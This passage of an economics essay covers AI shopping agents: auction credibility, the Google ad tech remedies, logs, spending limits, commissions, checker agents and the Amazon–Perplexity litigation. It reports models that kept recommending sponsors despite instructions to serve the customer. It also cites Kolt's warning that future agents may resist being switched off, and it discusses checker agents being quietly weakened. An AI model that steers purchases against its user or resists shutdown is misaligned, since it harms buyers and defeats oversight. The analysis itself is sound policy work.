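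Suppose two people bid $100 and $60 in a sealed second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner should pay $60, but the auctioneer can claim that the second bid was $95 and collect $35 more. The winner can't detect the lie from his own bid and payment, because he would also pay $95 if a rival had really bid that much. Akbarpour and Li repeat the confession of a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot until the auctioneer's wife found out.

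In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so a fictitious rival can't raise the price. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. An ascending auction avoids this problem because each bidder stays in until the price reaches his limit, and the risk of losing the sale keeps the auctioneer honest.

Suppose the rival drops out at 60 dollars, the auctioneer thinks the remaining bidder's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, and an unsold item is worth nothing to her. If she stops, she gets 60. If she invents bids up to 70, he stays in three times out of four, and she gets 52.50 on average. If she goes up to 95, he stays in one time out of eight, and she averages less than 12.

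Akbarpour and Li call their result a trilemma because none of the revenue-maximising auctions they study combines a single round of sealed bids, a simple best strategy for bidders and credibility. Each of the familiar formats has two of the three.

Later papers find that even the first-price auction is less secure than this suggests. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions (2025)* shows that a seller can profit by changing the timing or the reserve price during the auction. *Very Credible Auction (2026)* points out that a bidder who offers $100 for something he values at $120 will probably accept if the auctioneer then asks for $110. A payment mandate capped at $100 would help him, because the payment company would reject the higher charge.

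The same framework covers a middleman who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10 percent commission. If the seller asks 425 dollars, an honest middleman earns 42.50. A dishonest one can quote the buyer 450 and keep the extra 25, and neither side will notice unless they compare prices. A checkout signed by the seller prevents this, since the buyer's side receives the seller's own price. It doesn't prevent the purchase at 450 dollars in the running example, because both prices in that case are genuine and the agent chose the wrong one.

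### Google's advertising auctions

In online advertising, Google has for years acted for both buyers and sellers while also running auctions between them. When a web page loads, advertisers bid for the space on it in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Google offers AdWords, a tool that bids for advertisers, and DFP, a tool that sells space for website publishers. It also owns AdX, the exchange where it runs auctions between the two sides.

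Some of the accusations against Google resemble the fake second bid. In a lawsuit they filed in 2020, Texas and other states alleged that a secret Google programme called Project Bernanke dropped the second-highest bid from some auctions. With bids of 100, 60 and 40 cents, the winning advertiser would pay 60, the publisher would receive 40, and Google would use the remaining 20 to raise its advertisers' bids elsewhere. Google has rejected the claims.

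In the federal government's own case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She rejected the claim that it had monopolised a third market, for advertisers' tools. The core violation was a tie between Google's ad server, DFP, and its exchange, AdX, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*.

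Three of the policies that reinforced the tie directly affected the auctions. "First Look" gave AdX a chance to buy space before other exchanges could compete for it. Under "Last Look", AdX received the best rival bid before setting its own, so it could beat a bid of 2 dollars with 2.01. "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals. The government's expert estimated that ending the pricing rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, which would give publishers about 3.40 dollars more on every 100 dollars of advertising.

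These findings of self-preference are serious, but they don't establish that Google invented bids. National Law Review points out that the government never argued, and the court never found, that the final auction logic in DFP was part of the violation. Some accounts don't separate the two. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, writes that the ruling found policies to "manipulate ad auctions", which is a fair description of Last Look but could easily suggest falsified prices. Marketing Brew reports that the Federal Trade Commission has accused Amazon of secretly inflating prices in its own advertising auctions. Amazon strongly disagrees, and the accusation remains unproven.

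In September 2026, Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business but required something very close to a decision log. For each advertisement it serves, Google must provide a data file with the candidate prices, any adjustments to them and the reason the winner won. Publishers will also be able to get data on losing AdX bids. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. The Department of Justice (2026) adds that Google agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work and to stop AdWords from bidding in a discriminatory way.

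This design handles the completeness problem better than a log for a shopping agent would, because rival exchanges know what they bid. If an exchange offered $2 and its bid is missing from Google's file, the exchange can prove it. The monitor can then look in the source code for the cause.

Montoya doubts that the remedies will be enough. She argues that Google had a history of replacing one unfair policy with another, and notes that the court shortened the order from the 15 years the government wanted to six and rejected nearly all the protections against retaliation. A publisher that finds something odd in its data file may hesitate to complain about a company it depends on. The court answered that Google would still risk contempt sanctions and private lawsuits. No one can judge yet who is right. In November, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the parties were still working out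 the final judgment and that Google intended to appeal the finding that it had broken the law.

### Keeping the log and reading it

A log detailed enough to expose steering also reveals a lot about the buyer's private life. It contains her instructions, her spending limit and everything she considered buying, perhaps including medicines or a lawyer's services. Alavi and Nozari's selling model had to estimate what a customer would pay from the way her agent talked, but a seller who obtained the log could read her spending limit directly.

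The payment protocol reduces this risk by requiring the agent to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a verifier needs. Someone auditing commissions could likewise work from prices, commissions and ranks, without seeing the buyer's name or her other purchases. Those records are enough to test the agent's general policy, but an auditor investigating an individual complaint would need the whole file.

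Storing shopping records costs little. If the saved pages for one purchase take up two megabytes, a million customers who each make 20 purchases a year produce 40 terabytes. At 25 dollars a terabyte per month, the deployer pays about 1,000 dollars a month to keep a year's records, or about a tenth of a cent per customer each month. Advertising auctions are far more numerous, and replaying them is harder than storing their records. The court declined to make Google publish its auction code partly because a single function in DFP depends on a daily computation that runs for ten hours on 4,000 machines.

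Who keeps the log matters more. The deployer has the data but also the strongest motive to destroy it. When the government won its case in 2025, the Department of Justice claimed that Google had "destroyed and hid information" about its conduct. That is one party's account, but any deployer under suspicion would face the same temptation. A buyer who kept her own log would probably lose it by accident. An independent archive would reduce both risks, but it would cost money and attract thieves. A reasonable compromise is for the deployer to keep the log while the buyer, or an archive acting for her, keeps only the last hash, which reveals nothing about her purchases. The law would also have to set a minimum storage period and treat a missing log as evidence against the deployer. Otherwise the deployer could delete the log and leave the buyer with nothing to check her hash against. Under AP2,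 sellers and payment companies are expected to be able to produce mandates in a dispute, but the protocol leaves it to others to decide how long mandates must be kept.

Someone also has to read the log. In the inspection game, cheaper checks led to less steering, and software could compare a log with a ranking rule for a fraction of a cent. The buyer would still need a program from someone other than the agent's deployer, and a refund large enough to make a complaint worthwhile. Regulators and consumer groups can spread the cost of checking over many purchases. The seller who offered the item at 425 dollars and lost the sale would have the most reason to check. It knows its own price, loses money each time the agent passes it over, and needs to see only the entries about its own offers. But it would also complain when the agent had rejected it for slow delivery or bad reviews, so a neutral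 party would have to decide which complaints were valid.

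## Design constraints: limiting what the agent can do and gain

A log can show that an agent overpaid only after the money is gone, but limits set in advance can prevent some bad purchases. Constraints on action restrict what the agent may do, such as how much it may spend, while constraints on gain restrict what anyone behind the agent can earn from its choices. A spending cap works even against honest mistakes, but it stops only purchases that the buyer could describe beforehand. Banning commissions removes a reason to steer purchases, even in choices nobody could have described, though it does nothing about mistakes.

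### Limits on what the agent may do

Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, advises companies to divide an agent's authority rather than grant or withhold it as a whole. Searching, buying, paying, accepting a substitute and renewing a subscription can each need separate permission. A buyer might let her agent search anywhere but buy only from approved sellers, with a spending limit of 500 dollars and her approval required for any purchase above 200.

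These limits are much weaker if they exist only in the model's instructions. In the flight experiments, many models kept recommending sponsors after being instructed to serve only the customer. An ordinary program that enforces a limit of 500 will reject a payment of 510, even if text on a web page has led the model to attempt it. Signed mandates rely on checks of this sort. The limit holds only if the agent has no other way to pay, so the program should keep the card details away from the model.

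None of these limits stops the purchase at 450 dollars if both sellers are approved and the confirmation screen leaves out the cheaper offer. The buyer could lower the cap to 430 dollars, but she would need to know the going price already. If the cheaper seller then ran out of stock, the agent would buy nothing, even though the item is worth 500 dollars to her and she would have paid 450.

### Buy the cheapest match, otherwise ask

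A better rule requires the agent to buy the cheapest offer that matches the buyer's description, and to ask her before doing otherwise. The agent must then buy at 425 dollars or explain why not.

Suppose each question takes $3 worth of the buyer's time and the agent has to ask in 30 percent of purchases, perhaps because the cheapest item is refurbished. The rule then costs her an average of 90 cents per purchase. Steering at the 8 percent rate found earlier costs her $2 per purchase, so the rule saves her a net $1.10. It would stop being worthwhile if the agent asked in more than two thirds of purchases.

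That calculation assumes that the rule ends all steering, but a biased agent could still slant its questions. If it steered 8 percent of the purchases it asked about, the buyer would lose another 60 cents per purchase, bringing the total to $1.50, which is still less than $2.

The rule also needs a complete list of offers, so an ordinary program should send the price requests to the approved sellers and leave the model to judge which replies match.

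The rule works badly when quality differs in ways the buyer can't specify. Suppose one television costs 425 dollars and has a dull picture, so she would value it at 450 if she knew it well. Another costs 480, and she would value it at 580. The cheapest match leaves her 25 dollars better off than buying nothing, while the other would leave her 100 dollars better off. Following the rule costs her 75 dollars, three times the overpayment it was meant to prevent. She could have the agent ask her every time, but she delegated the choice because she doesn't know much about televisions.

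### Why instructions run out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation that might arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) compares the objective a developer gives an AI system to such a contract, because it leaves out things the developer wants but didn't think to mention. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract mentioned only boxes, because custom and law fill in the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can also draw on these unwritten terms.

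Many gaps in a buyer's instructions exist because filling them would take more time than it is worth. Suppose an instruction about foreign plugs would take a buyer 50 cents' worth of time to write and would save her 20 dollars in one purchase out of a hundred. For a single purchase, the instruction is worth only 20 cents on average, so she reasonably leaves it out. A deployer can write it once for a million customers, and sensible defaults are a large part of what makes an agent useful. But the deployer then decides how to fill the gaps, including those where its interests differ from the buyer's.

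The law deals with this problem for human agents through the duty of loyalty. As Kolt explains, the duty spares a principal from writing long and expensive instructions against every way an agent might take advantage of her. Without an equivalent for software, she must either write more rules or accept more risk. She will probably do a little of both, and some loss will remain.

### Control against knowledge

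How much freedom a buyer should give her agent depends on what its knowledge is worth to her. Let g be the amount by which a free and faithful choice beats the choice the rule would make, averaged over purchases. If she leaves the agent free, she gains g and loses two dollars to steering. If she imposes the rule, she pays 90 cents for questions. Freedom is better when

g − 2 > −0.90,

which means when g is more than 1.10 dollars.

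She should use the rule for a phone charger, where g is close to zero. For televisions, g may be 20 dollars or more, so she should let the agent choose even though it sometimes steers her. Steering is probably also worse for televisions, because a bad choice is harder to spot. If the agent steered one purchase in five and each steered purchase cost her 40 dollars, she would lose eight dollars per purchase on average, and g would have to exceed 7.10 dollars for her to be better off letting the agent choose.

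If nothing rewarded steering and the agent stopped doing it, she would do better to leave a competent agent free to choose, even when its knowledge added nothing, because she would save the 90 cents. Constraints on gain are therefore most useful for the purchases that rules handle worst.

### Limits on what the deployer may gain

The table shows how much more the deployer earns in the running example if its agent picks the 450-dollar offer instead of the 425-dollar one.

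| Arrangement | Deployer's extra income | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expensive seller pays commission | 6.75 dollars | Steering pays |
| No commissions | None | Someone else must pay for the agent |
| Commission passed to the buyer | None | The agent may overrate the rebate |
| Flat fee from the buyer | None | Nothing rewards a thorough search |
| Buyer pays 2 percent of the price | 0.50 dollars | A dearer item earns slightly more |
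| Ranking program can't see commissions | 6.75 dollars | The deployer can steer in other ways |

A commission passed on to the buyer is a discount. With the 1.5 percent commission rebated, the item at 450 dollars costs her 443.25, still 18.25 more than the offer at 425. But an item at 430 with the same commission would cost her 423.55, which beats the offer at 425, so the agent should compare prices after the rebate. A partial rebate also helps. If the deployer keeps a fifth of the commission, it earns 1.35 dollars by steering her to the item at 450, while she loses 19.60. Steering is then worthwhile for the deployer only if it values a dollar of hers at less than about 7 cents of its own, compared with 27 cents when it keeps the whole commission.

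If commissions are banned, the deployer has to cover its costs some other way. At the 8 percent rate, steered purchases bring in an average of 54 cents of commission per purchase and cost the buyer two dollars. She would be better off paying the 54 cents herself for an agent that accepts no commissions. But an agent advertised as free may look like the better deal, because her bill would show the fee but not the two dollars she loses to steering.

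An auditor can check the deployer's accounts for banned commissions without deciding which television was best. But a determined deployer could disguise the payments, for instance as an advertising contract with the same seller. The ban also doesn't cover a deployer that owns the shop.

Hiding payment data from the ranking program lets the deployer keep its income, but it works only if the data is also hidden from the people who write the agent's questions and choose its versions. Shopify sends developers the commission rate along with each product, and a developer could delete the rate before the model sees the list. In Li's experiment, however, slanted questions moved shoppers towards the sponsored product even though the recommender didn't know which one it was. The deployer could also keep whichever version of the ranking program earned the most.

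### Kolt's doubts and the firms behind the agent

Kolt argues that the usual remedies for disloyal agents work poorly for software. Bonuses fail because money doesn't motivate software. Monitoring is difficult even with human agents. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a principal chooses an agent for its specialised knowledge, so she can never fully check its work. People find it even harder to supervise a system built to outperform them. Monitoring also only identifies problems, without preventing or punishing them.

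Punishment is the third remedy, but a program has no money, liberty or reputation to lose. A principal can dismiss a human agent, but Kolt warns that software may be expensive to switch off once a business depends on it, and that some future agents may resist. If a developer made an agent value its own freedom so that the law could threaten to take it away, the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off.

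Kolt is right about the program, but bonuses and penalties can target the deployer, which has income and assets to lose and can change the agent's instructions. Kolt cites research suggesting that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage, and accepts liability as one of three principles for governing agents. Fines influence corporations, which don't feel shame either, by costing their owners and managers money. Switching off an agent may be hard for a factory that orders all its parts through one system, but a person who buys televisions through an app can usually install another.

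The reply doesn't solve Arrow's problem, because threatening the deployer with a fine doesn't make the agent's choice of television easier to judge. Kolt mentions a presumption of disloyalty that might help, which the agent's side could rebut by showing how the agent's actions served the user. Applied to deployers, this presumption would punish some honest ones who keep poor records, so it fits best where a commission has already created a conflict of interest.

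### A second agent as checker

Kolt describes using AI agents to monitor other AI agents as promising but potentially perilous. A checker can read every offer in the time a person needs to open the log. Suppose it catches 90 percent of steered purchases, wrongly flags 5 percent of faithful ones, and each warning takes three dollars' worth of the buyer's time. If she avoids the overpayment whenever the checker catches steering, she loses 20 cents per purchase to the steering it misses and about 35 cents to reading warnings. Her total loss is about 55 cents per purchase instead of two dollars, before the cost of running the checker.

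The result is much worse if the two agents share a weakness. If the buying model favours whichever offer comes first, a checker built on the same model may well approve a bad purchase for the same reason. If the checker catches only 30 percent of steered purchases, her cost rises to about 1.61 dollars. Wang found that models from different companies could favour opposite ends of a list. A checker from another developer that reads the offers in a different order should therefore repeat fewer of the mistakes.

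A more serious problem arises when the deployer pays for both the agent and the checker. A deployer that profits from steering has no reason to run a checker that stops the steering, and could quietly adjust the checker until it flags only trivial faults. The buyer, or an organisation that represents her, should choose and pay for the checker. The checker should also collect some prices itself, because otherwise it judges the purchase from a list that the first agent supplied.

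### An agent that belongs to the user

A buyer could go further and own the agent by downloading an open model, running it on her own computer and writing its standing instructions herself. No deployer would then take a commission, though tools could still return paid links and the model would keep whatever preferences it acquired in training. A model small enough for a home computer may also be less capable, which could cost her money even if the agent is loyal. In Anthropic's staff market, buyers with the weaker model paid $2.45 more for the same item.

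An agent that runs on the user's machine may not be fully under her control. Users install Perplexity's Comet browser on their own computers, but its shopping assistant depends on the company's servers. In late November 2026, two users sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet recorded the address of every website they visited even after they had turned off that data collection. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, one of them had used it for banking and for researching medical conditions. The allegations concern confidentiality rather than steering. They are unproven, and Perplexity had not responded when the report appeared.

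Most people will not run their own model, so they need a company they can trust to run one for them. *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, an outline by Consumer Reports, the American non-profit best known for testing products, is based on this idea. It treats the software and the organisation that operates it as one "agentic system", because software alone can't take on an agent's legal obligations. The consumer directs this system, which deals with shops and other companies for her. The outline proposes guarantees at five levels.

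| Level | What it should guarantee |
|---|---|
| Governance | The operator's own rules put consumers first |
| Data stewardship | The operator uses a consumer's data only for her benefit |
| Instructions and tools | The agent follows her preferences and avoids self-dealing |
| Communication between agents | Other agents learn what the agent wants and may agree to |
| Identity and payments | The system verifies who is buying and pays securely |

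The payment level mainly limits what the agent can do, while the governance level could limit what it gains, for example if the operator's bylaws banned commissions. Consumer Reports wants the agent to resist hidden kickbacks but doesn't say who would pay for the agent instead. A non-profit operator has no shareholders, but it still has to pay for computing. The design assumes that complex transactions will need fixed rules and human supervision for a long time. It is a framework that the organisation planned to develop further, and it has no test results, so it can't show that such an agent would serve buyers better.

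### When the shop refuses the user's agent

Even a loyal agent can't buy from a shop that blocks it. Suppose one large shop has the best price on a fifth of a buyer's purchases, beating the next-best price by 15 dollars on average. An agent that can't use the shop costs her an average of three dollars per purchase, more than the two dollars she would lose to steering. She might reasonably prefer a slightly disloyal agent that the shop allows.

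Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the main legal test of this problem. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It won a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, but an appeals court suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

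On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical point that decided the appeal. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers.

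Amazon had also claimed that it would be harmed because the assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The court found this evidence weak and abstract, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Agents do make poor choices, but Amazon is not a neutral judge of them. Perplexity said Amazon objects because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity has its own interest in the case, but an agent that skips the advertisements would cost a shop money even if it bought the same goods.

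The decision is narrower than it seems. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and in a footnote they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but warns that Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on that post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the decision means for users. If they are the ones who access Amazon's computers, Amazon might pursue them instead of Perplexity, and they have accepted its terms.

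Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court let the ruling stand on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Ten days later, Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a notice saying an unauthorised agent had violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law.

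On 1 December 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the assistant worked through a user's own computer, so the result could differ if it works differently on a phone. No court has decided whether Amazon may use its terms to keep out every agent it hasn't approved.

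A shop has some good reasons to want a say in which agents can use it. It has to protect accounts from theft, and Amazon argues that agents should operate openly, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its user can lose access because the agent was honest with the shop. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and let shops refuse them only for specific reasons, such as unsafe handling of passwords, would protect both sides better than a general veto. Without such a rule, a shop could admit only agents that agree to show its sponsored offers, and the buyer would be safest having her agent list every shop that turned it away.
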